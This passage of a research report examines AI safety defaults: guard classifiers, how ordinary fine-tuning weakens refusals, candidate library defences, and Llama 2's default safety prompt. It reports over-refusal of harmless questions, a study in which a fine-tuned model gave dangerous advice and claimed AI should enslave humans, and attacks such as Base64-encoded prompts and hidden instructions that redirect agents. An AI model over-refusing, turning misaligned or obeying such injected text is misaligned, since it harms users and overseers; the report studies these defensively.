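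Other measurements of the Llama Guard family support a lower figure, but they vary. Mozilla.ai's page lists false-positive rates of 2.8% on XSTest and 12.6% on OR-Bench, two sets of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kuamr, Birur and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of Llama Guard on two sets of ordinary requests. If all of those requests were harmless, the reported F1 scores correspond to false-positive rates of about 1% on one set and 5% on the other. At those rates, the salon chatbot would block roughly 100 or 480 of its 9,900 harmless requests.

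Checking both requests and replies further increases the number of false alarms. If each check independently flagged 11% of harmless messages, the two together would interrupt about 21% of harmless exchanges. The true figure would be lower because the errors probably overlap, since a message about killing tends to get a reply about killing.

### Memory and delay

Meta's sample code loads Llama Guard 4 at two bytes per parameter, so its 12 billion parameters occupy about 24 gigabytes. The model can run on a single graphics card, as its model card states, but it would take all the memory of an RTX 3090, a high-end consumer card. If the salon company's server has one graphics card of that size, the classifier won't fit alongside the chatbot already running on it.

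Many developers run chat models smaller than this classifier. A chat model with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 gigabytes uncompressed, or about 4 if the developer compresses it to half a byte per parameter, as many Ollama users do. The uncompressed classifier would take six times as much memory as the compressed chat model. Compressing the classifier the same way would reduce it to about 6 gigabytes, still more than the chat model, and might make it less accurate. Even Meta's compressed version of Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters, needs less memory than an uncompressed Llama Guard 4.

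Smaller classifiers avoid most of this. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a version with 0.6 billion parameters, which would take a little over 1 gigabyte of memory. *GLiGuard* (2026) introduces one with 0.3 billion, and its developers report that it outscored Llama Guard 4 and ran up to 16.6 times faster than classifiers built on language models. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) proposes classifiers that run on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics card. Both papers advocate the tools they test.

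Delay seems to be a smaller problem, although measurements differ widely. *RealGuard* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 62 milliseconds per message for Llama Guard 4, running messages in batches of eight. At that speed, checking both the request and the reply would add about an eighth of a second, which few customers would notice in a reply that takes several seconds. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* reports a similar 50 to 90 milliseconds for guard models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on an RTX 3090.

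Kumar and colleagues reported that Llama Guard took 0.96 to 1.54 seconds, more than fifteen times as long. Differences in hardware, batching and message length could explain much of the gap. The researchers also work for Enkrypt AI, which sells a guardrail that took about 0.05 seconds in the same tests. A developer with a slow or overloaded server might still see similar delays with Llama Guard.

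A classifier's speed depends as much on the length of its answer as on the size of the model. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 answered in 29 milliseconds, while the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard took 33. The larger model was slightly faster because it wrote about 3 tokens and Qwen3Guard wrote about 12. GuardReasoner, which writes a rationale of more than 260 tokens before its label, took 425 to 792 milliseconds depending on its size. Sreedhar and colleagues trained guards to reason in a single sentence of about 15 tokens. These guards scored as well on standard safety tests as guards that wrote about 300 tokens, but did somewhat worse on custom policies.

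### How the classifiers compare

Wu and colleagues, at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology and the oil company Aramco, ran the broadest recent comparison. They tested 18 classifiers, none of them their own. They took harmful prompts, including disguised attacks, from S-Eval and harmless ones from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Four chat models answered the prompts, two of them edited so that they rarely refuse. Three other language models then voted on whether each text was safe, and people reviewed the cases where none of the three could quote valid evidence for the verdict.

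The table combines their F1 scores with the delays that Liu and colleagues measured.

| Classifier | Parameters | F1 on requests | F1 on replies | Delay per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 9 billion | 60% | 58% | Not measured |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 12 billion | 67% | 63% | 62 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 8 billion | 73% | 66% | 29 ms |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 0.6 billion | 85% | 82% | 33 ms |
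| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | 20 billion | 87% | 81% | Not measured |
| YuFeng-XGuard (Alibaba) | 8 billion | 88% | 86% | 34 ms |

The smallest classifier in the table beats Llama Guard 4 by almost 20 points, so a default-on guard would be much cheaper to run than one that uses Meta's model. Some of that lead may come from the test. One of the three voting models was Alibaba's, and Alibaba makes several of the best-scoring classifiers. Meta also trained Llama Guard on its own definition of harm, which differs from the one the voters applied. Meta gives such differences as its reason for leaving competitors out of its own model card.

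Liu and colleagues got similar results when they compared RealGuard, a competing guard they developed at two Chinese universities, with other guards on public datasets. In classifying requests, Llama Guard 4 scored 66%, Llama Guard 3 scored 69%, and the smallest Qwen3Guard scored 74% or 81%, depending on how the researchers treated borderline cases. In both studies, the newer Llama Guard did worse on text than the older one, although Meta claims an improvement in its model card.

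The scores behind averages like these vary widely with the messages tested. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 4 scored 98% on two sets of bluntly harmful prompts and 51% on ToxicChat, which contains real conversations between people and a chatbot. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* tested six guard models as their makers shipped them and concluded that they are unreliable across tasks. Developers who never test the classifier they install can't tell which of these results applies to them.

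Disguised requests defeat nearly all of these classifiers. Wu and colleagues found that Llama Guard 4's F1 on replies fell to 16%, and gpt-oss-safeguard's to 8%, for prompts written in a code such as Base64. This matters less for the salon company, whose visitors mostly don't encode their questions, than for a service that attracts determined attackers.

Azure is the one service in the previous section whose customers get a full content filter by default. Kumar and colleagues tested Microsoft's standalone moderation service, Azure Content Safety. It scored 1.000 on two sets of ordinary requests, so it blocked almost nothing harmless. It scored about 0.8 on two sets of attacks but below 0.2 on three others, including 0.010 on a set of harmful queries called SAGE. Enkrypt AI competes with Microsoft in this market and created SAGE, and the filter inside Azure OpenAI may use different settings.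 Still, the low scores suggest that a filter can be almost unnoticeable partly because it misses many harmful requests.

### What the categories leave out

Llama Guard 4 labels text, and most of its categories describe things a chatbot might write. An agent, meaning a chatbot that can also operate other software, can do harm with text that looks innocent. If the salon company connects its bot to the booking system, a visitor might talk the bot into cancelling every appointment on Saturday. The command would contain a date and an instruction, and neither fits a hazard category. The only category about actions is the one for code tools, which covers things like crashing a server or breaking out of an isolated environment.

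A customer's note could also contain hidden instructions telling the bot to email the client list to a stranger. Meta offers Prompt Guard 2 for such attacks, so a team would need a second classifier. Llama Guard is a language model that reads the attacker's text, and Meta warns that the hidden instructions might change its classification.

Some listed hazards are also hard to judge from text alone. Meta says that judging defamation, intellectual property and election hazards can require up-to-date facts, and it recommends more complex systems for products where these hazards matter. The list doesn't include invented refund policies, perhaps the most likely harm from a salon chatbot.

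Llama Guard 4's self-harm category covers less than its name suggests. The original Llama Guard's guidelines treated any reply to someone who expressed an intent to hurt themselves as inappropriate unless it linked to health resources. The newer category covers only replies that enable, encourage or endorse self-harm. If a teenager tells the salon bot that she has been cutting herself and it answers with opening hours, the reply breaks no rule. Even when the classifier flags a message, it can't supply a helpline number, so someone at the company has to have written a response that includes one.

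In other cases the default policy will block the service a business exists to provide. One of the policy's categories is specialised medical, legal or financial advice, so a pharmacy's chatbot could trigger it in normal use. Wu and colleagues found a similar error in gpt-oss-safeguard, which labelled a general overview of investment products as unqualified financial advice. The original Llama Guard learned to ignore categories that a developer deletes from the list, but the pharmacy would have to know about the list to change it.

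### Would careless developers leave it on?

Engineers are more likely to hear about the harmless messages a classifier blocks than the harmful ones it misses. If the salon chatbot receives 100 messages a day, one of them harmful, the error rates on Meta's card imply that the classifier blocks about 11 harmless messages daily, and some of those customers will complain. It misses the harmful message on roughly one day in three, and probably nobody tells the company. The engineers get regular complaints about the filter and almost no evidence that it works, so any adjustment they make is likely to weaken it.

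Developers could turn the guard off even sooner if it uses too much memory. If a default-on guard the size of Llama Guard 4 stops the chatbot from loading on the company's only graphics card, the engineers will look up the error message and disable the guard the same day. A classifier with 0.6 billion parameters would probably fit in the remaining memory, and the comparisons above suggest that it need not be less accurate.

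Whoever sets the default also has to choose how strict it should be. Qwen3Guard labels some messages as borderline, and a program can treat these as harmful (the strict setting) or as safe (the loose setting). In Liu and colleagues' tests, the smallest version caught 94% of harmful requests on the strict setting and 77% on the loose one, but its overall accuracy was 84% on the strict setting and 90% on the loose one.

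The loose version could still prevent more harm if enough additional developers kept it on. Suppose these catch rates are rough values for *e*, the share of harmful replies prevented, and that 10% of careless developers would add a filter anyway, as assumed earlier. If half of them kept the strict version, making it default-on would prevent an additional (0.5 − 0.1) × 0.94, or about 38 percentage points, of harmful replies. The loose version would match that if 60% kept it. Nobody has published retention figures for either setting, but fewer complaints could plausibly lead another ten in every hundred developers to keep the filter. Loosening helps only up to a point, because a filter that caught as little as Azure's did on SAGE would prevent almost nothing even if every developer kept it.

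## What does ordinary fine-tuning do to a model's safety, and could library defaults prevent it?

A safety classifier checks the inputs and outputs of the salon company's model. The model's own refusals are a separate protection, which the engineers may have weakened when they fine-tuned the model on eighteen thousand support tickets. None of the tickets was harmful, but fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safety training, and the person running it normally sees no sign that this has happened.

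Fine-tuning shows the model a message and the reply it should have given, then adjusts the model's parameters to make that reply more likely. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment. The batch size is the number of examples the software averages over before each adjustment, and an epoch is one pass through all the data. Many developers use LoRA, a method that needs less computing power because it freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of extra ones. An engineer who copies a training script also copies all these choices.

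### How much safety does harmless data remove?

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) made the problem widely known. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI lets customers fine-tune over the internet. They trained each for one epoch on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, then sent it 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that Meta or OpenAI prohibits. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5. The share of replies rated most harmful rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning on Dolly, another general collection, did slightly less damage.

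The researchers used the officially recommended settings for Llama, so a developer who followed the instructions could expect something similar. The fine-tuned models also kept their ordinary abilities, so the salon engineers would find nothing wrong if they tested only whether the bot could explain a refund. In every run that used harmless data, fraud and malware were among the categories where refusals were weakest, so a phishing email is one of the requests the salon bot is most likely to have stopped refusing.

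*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect from much less data. After training on 100 randomly chosen Alpaca examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 75.4% of harmful requests, up from 6.2% (this share is called the attack success rate). For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. The worst case was a Llama model that had first been given extra safety training, whose rate rose from 0% to 85.7%. With batches of 20 and five epochs, training on 100 examples adjusted the model's weights only 25 times.

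Those figures come from a harsh setup, though. The researchers retrained all of the model's parameters at a fairly high learning rate, and the same 25 adjustments cut Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 69% to 55%. A developer might well notice such a large drop. When the researchers used LoRA on the same 100 examples, the model answered only 2.4% of harmful requests, fewer than before.

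LoRA did not protect Llama for long. After 5,000 examples the share was 44.8%, while the MMLU score had fallen by only about three points. The salon company has more than three times as many examples and would probably use LoRA, so it could end up with a model that seems fine but refuses far less. But Qwen's share rose only from 7.3% to 9.1% after the same training on the same examples.

The kind of training data also makes a difference. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one Llama model on school maths problems and another on questions paired with database code. After 20 epochs, the maths model answered 14.5% of harmful requests and the code model answered 45%.

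| Study | Model | Harmless training data | Harmful requests answered, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca, 1 epoch | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca, 1 epoch | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 100 Alpaca examples, all parameters | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 100 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% |
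| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 5,000 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 6.2% | 44.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 5,000 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 7.3% | 9.1% |
| Zhang, Ma and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Maths problems, 20 epochs | 1.5% | 14.5% |
| Zhang, Ma and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Database code, 20 epochs | 1.5% | 45.0% |

All three studies took their harmful requests from the set that Qi and colleagues built, but they used different judges, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

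Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues found much less damage when they fine-tuned four small models on five harmless datasets with LoRA (*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, 2026). Safety generally got worse in the first two epochs and then recovered. By the end, the two largest models were about as safe as when they started, and only the smallest was less safe on average.

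They also found a flaw in how harm was measured. Two of the datasets teach a model to answer with a single letter or word, and models trained on them answered harmful requests the same way. Llama Guard, the judge, labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. Some of the harm reported in the literature may therefore come from models that have become useless. This is less of a worry for Alpaca and Dolly, which teach a model to reply in full sentences.

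Chance also affects how harmful a fine-tuned model becomes. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety* repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, which decides things like the order of the examples. In one setup, harmfulness scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Harmfulness rose in every combination of model and dataset the paper tested, but the size of the increase could not be predicted from the data alone.

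### Why would harmless examples weaken refusals?

One explanation is that refusals depend heavily on the first few words of a reply. A reply usually goes on to refuse if it opens with "I'm sorry" and to help if it opens with "Sure". Safety training may mostly change how likely each opening is and leave the rest of the model much as it was. Fine-tuning data consists almost entirely of helpful answers, so each example makes a helpful opening a little more likely.

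Guo and colleagues tested this by forcing the damaged models to begin their replies with a refusal phrase, without changing any parameters. The worst model went from answering 85.7% of harmful requests to 34.9%, and another went from 59.6% to 2.1%. They also found that when the model processed harmful requests after fine-tuning, its internal signal for refusing was still there, but the signal for complying had grown stronger. When they copied the state of the last layer from the undamaged version, refusals almost fully returned. It seems the model could still tell that a request was harmful but had mostly lost the link between noticing this and refusing.

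Another explanation is how far fine-tuning moves the parameters. *AsFT*, a 2025 workshop paper, describes a "narrow safety basin". Changing a model's parameters along the line between their values with and without safety training kept it safe, while changes at right angles to that line quickly made it less safe. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, found something similar by adding random noise to a model's parameters. Refusals disappeared at a noise level where the model was still nearly as useful as before. Training for an unrelated purpose moves the parameters in many directions, and safety is one of the first things to degrade.

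Harmless examples can also affect a model in similar ways to harmful ones. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Offset Learning* that people should look at how an example requires the model's behavior to change. Suppose a model wrongly refuses a harmless message, and the training data contains a helpful answer to it. Training on that example teaches the model to answer where it would have refused. Under some conditions, this also makes it more likely to answer requests that really are harmful.

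The salon engineers could run into this while doing something sensible. After a few false refusals like the one about the highlights, they might collect similar messages and train the bot to answer them. The researchers needed deliberately chosen examples to do serious damage, and ordinary harmless data did only modest damage in their tests. Training on a handful of messages is therefore probably safe, but training on a large batch of corrected false refusals might not be.

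Researchers disagree about whether a few bad examples cause most of the damage to a model's safety. If they did, a library could protect developers by filtering them out. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a model on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety, selected using a method from earlier work. Filtering helped somewhat, but most of the damage remained. The model answered 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples.

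*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety* had a model write its own answers to the questions in Dolly and Alpaca, then trained the model on those answers. This did far less harm to safety than training on answers people had written, which suggests that the harm comes more from the answers than from the training process. The salon's tickets contain replies from human support staff, in a style the model would not have produced, so they are the riskier kind of training data.

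### When training goes wrong more broadly

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves when nobody has asked for anything harmful. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, paired with answers that contained security holes and didn't mention them. The trained model then gave dangerous advice or claimed that AI should enslave humans in about 20% of its replies to a selected set of open questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave no such replies.

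In one version of the experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a security class. The code was equally bad, but the model didn't become malicious elsewhere. In the original version, the model had apparently learned something like deceiving its user, not just writing bad code.

A careless developer wouldn't put together 6,000 sabotaged answers, but might train a model on years of unreviewed code or on tickets in which staff misled customers about refunds. Most such datasets would also contain many good examples, so the effect would probably be weaker, though the experiment doesn't show by how much. Safety tests that only count refusals could miss the effect, because the models trained on insecure code still refused many harmful requests.

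### Could better settings prevent it?

The easiest fix is to change settings that every training script already contains. Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage to safety. Kim and colleagues argued that much of the reported damage comes from poor settings. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, varying the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and gradient accumulation, which combines several batches before each update to the model.

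After fine-tuning, the model answered 16% of harmful requests with ordinary settings and 4.6% with the best settings found. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of how well models follow instructions, rose slightly, from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. When the model was fine-tuned on the Alpaca dataset, the better settings cut the share of harmful requests it answered from 18.5% to 8.1%, and its MT-Bench score fell a little.

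The 4.6% figure makes the well-tuned model look safer than it is, because the requests were blunt and the replies were scored by keyword matching, which counts a reply as safe if it contains a phrase from a list of refusals. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised requests, the well-tuned model still answered 49%, compared with 57.5% for the ordinary one. Its score on difficult but harmless prompts dropped from 80% to 75%, which suggests more false refusals.

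The researchers found the best settings by trial and error, which they describe as costly. A library would have to choose one set of defaults for everybody, and nobody has shown that the same settings work across models.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, give reasons to doubt that a low default learning rate would be enough to keep models safe. They trained three models on seven tasks, including medical questions, translation and coding, at learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.0002. The higher rate did more damage to the safety of all three models on most tasks. But Mistral-7B became substantially less safe even at the lower rate. Its safety training was weak to begin with, and it answered 65.5% of the requests in one test before any fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety* also used 0.00002 with LoRA, and harmfulness rose substantially in every case.

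*DataRx* also found that the higher learning rate generally gave better results on the task, so a developer who measured only task accuracy would choose the riskier setting. This result seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, who reported little or no loss of quality.

The two results may be compatible. Kim and colleagues gave the slower settings more epochs to catch up, while the models in *DataRx* trained for one. The main drawback of a low learning rate may be longer training rather than lower quality, in which case developers would pay for the safer default by renting the graphics card for longer. The studies also measured different things, since MT-Bench tests general helpfulness and *DataRx* tested the specific jobs the models had trained for, which matter more to a business such as a salon.

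LoRA is also a kind of setting, and a good one on this evidence. Kim and colleagues found that it cut the share of harmful requests answered to 3.7%, lower than with their best settings for full fine-tuning. It's also cheaper, so many careless developers choose it anyway. But the 5,000-example result shows that for some models it only delays the damage.

### Parameter averaging

Kim and colleagues also proposed keeping a running average of the parameters during training. After every adjustment, the software updates the average like this:

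θ_avg ← η × θ_avg + (1 − η) × θ

Here θ is the newest parameters and η is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much weight earlier parameters get. The average starts as the original model. With this method, the share of harmful requests answered fell to 2.7% after fine-tuning on Dolly and 3.1% after fine-tuning on Alpaca. Unlike the best-tuned settings, it didn't lower the score on difficult harmless prompts by more than half a point.

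The researchers attribute the result to the average retaining the original model's safety knowledge. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, because at their best value of η, 0.25, the original's direct share of the average drops below 0.1% after five adjustments. Averaging may instead work by smoothing out sudden jumps, but the paper doesn't establish why it works. At η = 0.4, the model answered no harmful requests but learned its task less well, scoring 3.29 on MT-Bench against 4.46 for ordinary training.

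Averaging is a promising default because it needs no safety data, takes only a little extra storage, and worked with fixed settings on models from three makers. However, all the evidence comes from the people who proposed it, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. The averaged Llama also still answered 37% of the disguised requests.

### Mixing in refusals

A library could add examples of refusals to the developer's data. In 2023, Qi and colleagues proposed that the open-source community build trainers that mix in safety data by default. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, adding 250 safety examples reduced the share of harmful replies from 31.8% to 21.8%. Adding 1,000 did no better, at 22.1%, and the model was still much less safe than before fine-tuning.

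Later results from adding safety examples to fine-tuning data vary widely, and the choice of examples seems to explain much of the difference. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues added one safety example for every hundred task examples. When they drew the safety examples at random from a dataset called Aegis, Llama 3 answered 7.5% of harmful requests on average, down from 20.2% without any safety examples. With examples from BeaverTails, another well-known safety dataset, it answered 59.2%, which the researchers attribute to noisy examples in that dataset.

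So a careless team that added a respectable-looking safety dataset could nearly triple the problem. This is an argument for a default, because a library's maintainers could test the examples once for everyone. But a poor choice would reach everyone who kept the default.

*DataRx* chooses better safety examples by comparing the model's own reply to a harmful request with the reply in the safety dataset. It favours examples where the model's reply falls furthest short of a refusal, because teaching a model to refuse things it already refuses adds little. Llama 3 answered 4.3% of harmful requests after training on examples chosen this way from Aegis, and 13.7% with examples from BeaverTails. Accuracy on the tasks generally stayed within about two points. But lower harm generally came with more false refusals, which the salon's customers would notice before anyone noticed the benefit.

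Adding the refusals after fine-tuning may work better. Guo and colleagues took the models they had damaged with 100 harmless examples and trained them on 10 safety examples, which cut the share of harmful requests answered to 0%. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. This fits their finding that the model still recognises harmful requests, since it only has to relearn to refuse them.

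Scores on general tests mostly held up after the repair, although one model's score on a reading test fell by more than ten points. Those tests don't measure false refusals, and a model can easily reach 0% by refusing too much. Still, training on 50 short examples would take a graphics card very little time, so this repair is one of the more promising candidates for a default.

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach et al., 2026) describes another method for repairing the model after training. It makes harmful replies less likely and is designed to leave the model's other behavior unchanged. Bach et al. report that task performance stayed the same or improved.

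### Training without the safety prompt

Another option is to leave the safety system prompt out during training and add it at deployment, as Lyu and colleagues (2024) recommend in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*. The prompt remains more effective this way because a model that sees it next to thousands of helpful answers during training may learn to disregard it. They tested this on maths, medical and general instruction data and found that it substantially reduced the rise in unsafe behaviour.

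Training without a safety prompt and adding one at deployment takes almost no computing time, but it goes against the ordinary practice of using the same prompt format for both, so that the model sees inputs like those it was trained on. A library could handle this by training without the safety prompt and then saving a chat template that inserts it. The salon engineers would get the safety prompt without doing anything, until they replaced it with their own system prompt.

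### Blocking the harmful part of each update

The most technical candidates try to separate the part of the training that teaches the task from the part that damages safety. SafeLoRA does this after training has finished. According to Vishnubhotla and colleagues, it first compares the parameters of the safety-trained model with those of the base version, which has had no safety training, and treats the difference as showing where safety is encoded. It then checks how closely LoRA's changes match that difference and, where the match is poor, keeps only the part of the change that does match. It needs no data or further training, but it does need both versions of the model, and some makers publish only the finished one.

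Protecting safety during fine-tuning can greatly reduce how much a model learns. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) compared SafeLoRA with plain fine-tuning on Qwen-3.5-4B. On two simple tasks, judging the mood of a sentence and sorting news stories, SafeLoRA kept the model about as safe as it started and barely changed accuracy. On maths problems it was equally safe, but accuracy was 13.5%, compared with 63.3% for plain fine-tuning. Before any maths training, the original model scored 28% and the version with safety training scored 17%, so SafeLoRA had removed all the gains from the maths training and a bit more. Several of the other methods in the comparison aim to resist deliberately harmful training data, so the test may have been harsher than a typical company's project. But a developer who lost fifty points of accuracy to a default would soon turn it off.

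Safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), developed by Zhang, Ma and colleagues, filters each adjustment to the model during training. They found that the adjustments relevant to safety lie in only a few directions, and that a single safety example is enough to estimate the main one. SPF removes only the part of each adjustment that pushes against those directions. They report that it kept performance on the task and recovered nearly all of the original safety, even when the training data was deliberately harmful. If that holds up, SPF would suit a library well, because one example is easy to include and the developer never sees it. It would need testing by other groups first, because SafeLoRA did badly on maths when another group tested it.

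The same researchers also tested four older methods. Three mix or alternate safety examples with the task data, and the fourth, DeepAlign, focuses on the first words of the reply. All four weakened as training went on. After 20 epochs of training on database code, Llama answered 45% of harmful requests with no protection, 38.5% with simple mixing and 25% with DeepAlign. A default that works well after one epoch may therefore have worn off if the developer keeps training.

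### What do the libraries do now?

Four free tools cover a large part of small-scale fine-tuning: TRL (from Hugging Face), Axolotl, Unsloth and LLaMA-Factory. Azure's fine-tuning service is a hosted alternative. The table shows their settings as of 2025, but the projects revise them often.

| Tool | Learning rate | Examples per adjustment, on one graphics card | Safety measure unless asked | Safety test after training unless asked |
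|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | 0.00002 built in; 0.0002 in its LoRA example | 8 | None | None |
| Axolotl | 0.0002 in its Llama 3 LoRA example | 8 | None | None |
| Unsloth | 0.0002 in its starter notebooks | 8 | None | None |
| LLaMA-Factory | 0.0001 in its Llama 3 LoRA example | 8 | None | None |
| Azure OpenAI fine-tuning | Chosen by the service | Chosen by the service | Screens the training data for harmful content | Tests the model and blocks deployment if it fails |

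None of the four free tools adds refusals, averages parameters or checks whether the finished model still refuses. Developers can build these protections themselves, but they would first have to know that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety* suggests that most well-intentioned developers probably don't know this.

The libraries' default and example learning rates are at the risky end of the range in the studies. TRL's built-in rate of 0.00002 is the one Qi and colleagues used for Llama, but they used batches of 128 examples where TRL uses 8, and they found that smaller batches generally did more harm. The LoRA examples in TRL, Axolotl and Unsloth use 0.0002, the higher of the two rates in *DataRx*. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) found that harm rose to a plateau above 0.00005 and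 suggested a lower rate as a simple remedy. Unsloth's notebooks include a comment advising a cut to 0.00002 for long runs, but a hurried developer can easily skip it.

Learning rates for LoRA and for full training aren't directly comparable, because LoRA changes far fewer parameters and needs larger steps. The tools' default rates are reasonable for learning a task quickly. Lowering them might also achieve less than hoped, because few careless developers rely on them. They copy an example that sets the learning rate explicitly. If TRL's maintainers halved its built-in rate, anyone following last year's tutorial would train exactly as before.

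A protection built into the training code would avoid this problem. Kim and colleagues tested parameter averaging with TRL's default learning rate of 0.00002 and batch size of 8. Hugging Face could in principle turn averaging on without changing any other default, and scripts that people had already copied would use it once they updated the library. It could add a short round of refusal examples at the end of training in the same way.

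### Testing the model after training

Azure is the only one of the five that checks anything by default. It screens the data before training, but harmless tickets contain nothing for the screening to find. Screening can also miss obviously harmful data, as in 2023, when OpenAI's let through all 100 of the harmful examples that Qi and colleagues uploaded. Azure's second check is more useful here. After training, Microsoft tests whether the model produces harmful content, and the customer can't deploy a model that fails. Microsoft doesn't seem to have published how often a harmless dataset leads to a failure, so it's unclear whether the test would catch a model that had lost a third of its refusals or only one that had lost nearly all.

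A free library could run a short test and print the result, though it can't block anyone from using a model on their own machine. Running a few hundred requests through a small model takes minutes. The salon engineers might learn for the first time that their version answers 45 of 100 harmful requests, while the original model answered 6.

If the test used Llama Guard as the judge, the software would have to load a second model and recognise one-letter replies as broken. The test should also compare the fine-tuned model with the original, since Mistral-7B would fail any absolute standard even before fine-tuning. A small difference wouldn't mean much, because results shift with the random seed.

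Printing a number changes nothing by itself, and some developers would scroll past it. Offering to add 50 refusals and test again, with yes as the default answer, would work better. Developers who build content-moderation tools or write crime fiction might decline for good reasons, but the salon engineers would have no particular reason to.

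## What happened to AI protections that shipped switched on?

Fine-tuning libraries don't yet add refusals by default, so nobody knows whether developers would keep them. There is a longer record for other protections that companies shipped switched on. Meta put a safety prompt in front of conversations with Llama 2, the makers of Stable Diffusion added a filter to the image generator, and Google filtered the text going into and out of its Gemini models. Meta and Google have since turned those defaults off.

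Each case is a rough natural experiment, because a default reached many developers at once and outsiders could test what it did. But most of the measurements come from laboratories. They cover how much harm a protection prevented (*e* in the earlier formula) and how often it got in the way. They provide very little evidence about *r*, the share of careless developers who kept it.

### Llama 2's system prompt

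Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 with sample code that inserted a system prompt whenever the developer hadn't written one. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks on language models, reproduces the text. The prompt told the model to be helpful, respectful and honest while being safe, and to avoid anything harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal. It told the model to stay unbiased and positive, to explain why a nonsensical question made no sense, and not to share false information when it didn't know the answer.

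Few developers would object to those instructions, but many objected to the results. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) measured the problem in *XSTest* with 250 harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as where to buy a can of coke, and 200 harmful questions that resemble them. They put all 450 to the largest Llama 2 chat model, with and without the default prompt, and sorted the replies by hand.

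The model refused 38% of the harmless questions outright with the prompt and 14% without it. It partly refused another 21.6% with the prompt and 15.6% without it, for instance by declining and then answering anyway. When asked how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty, the model with the prompt replied that it could not explain how to harm anyone, in a game or in real life. On the set's 25 questions built on figures of speech, which are similar to the salon owner's message about her client and the highlights, the model fully or partly refused 80% with the prompt and 36% without it.

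The prompt added almost no protection. With or without it, the model never fully answered a harmful question. Adding the prompt turned four partial refusals into full ones, but it also made the model refuse 60 more of the harmless questions outright. The harmful questions are all blunt single sentences, so the prompt may have helped more against longer or disguised requests.

Meta changed course within months. In *Llama 2*, the guide that accompanies the model's code, Meta reported feedback about false refusals, gave "overly broad instructions to be cautious" as an example of their cause, and recommended no system prompt by default. It kept the old prompt as an example for anyone who wanted to experiment. Röttger and colleagues report that Meta acted in response to an early draft of their paper and to other criticism. The guide also mentions that developers can add safety classifiers, so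 after the change all the protections around the model were opt-in.

### Why the same prompt helps some models and hurts others

A safety prompt might help a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it might just make the model more likely to refuse. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested both ideas on eight open models in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*. They used pairs of questions that share a verb, such as how to construct a sturdy bridge and how to construct a false narrative, and examined each model's internal state after it read a question.

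The models already separated harmful questions from harmless ones without a safety prompt, and adding one didn't noticeably sharpen the distinction. It made refusals more likely for both kinds of question. That helps a model that refuses too little, but it makes a model that already refuses nearly everything harmful worse, because almost all the extra refusals are of harmless questions.

The two studies in the table used different questions and judges, so comparisons are safest within a row. Röttger and colleagues' rows count only full refusals and full answers.

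| Model, prompt and study | Harmless refused, no prompt | Harmless refused, with prompt | Harmful answered, no prompt | Harmful answered, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, Meta's prompt (Röttger and colleagues) | 14% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B, Meta's prompt (Zheng and colleagues) | 4% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Code Llama 7B, Meta's prompt (Zheng and colleagues) | 6% | 20% | 4% | 1% |
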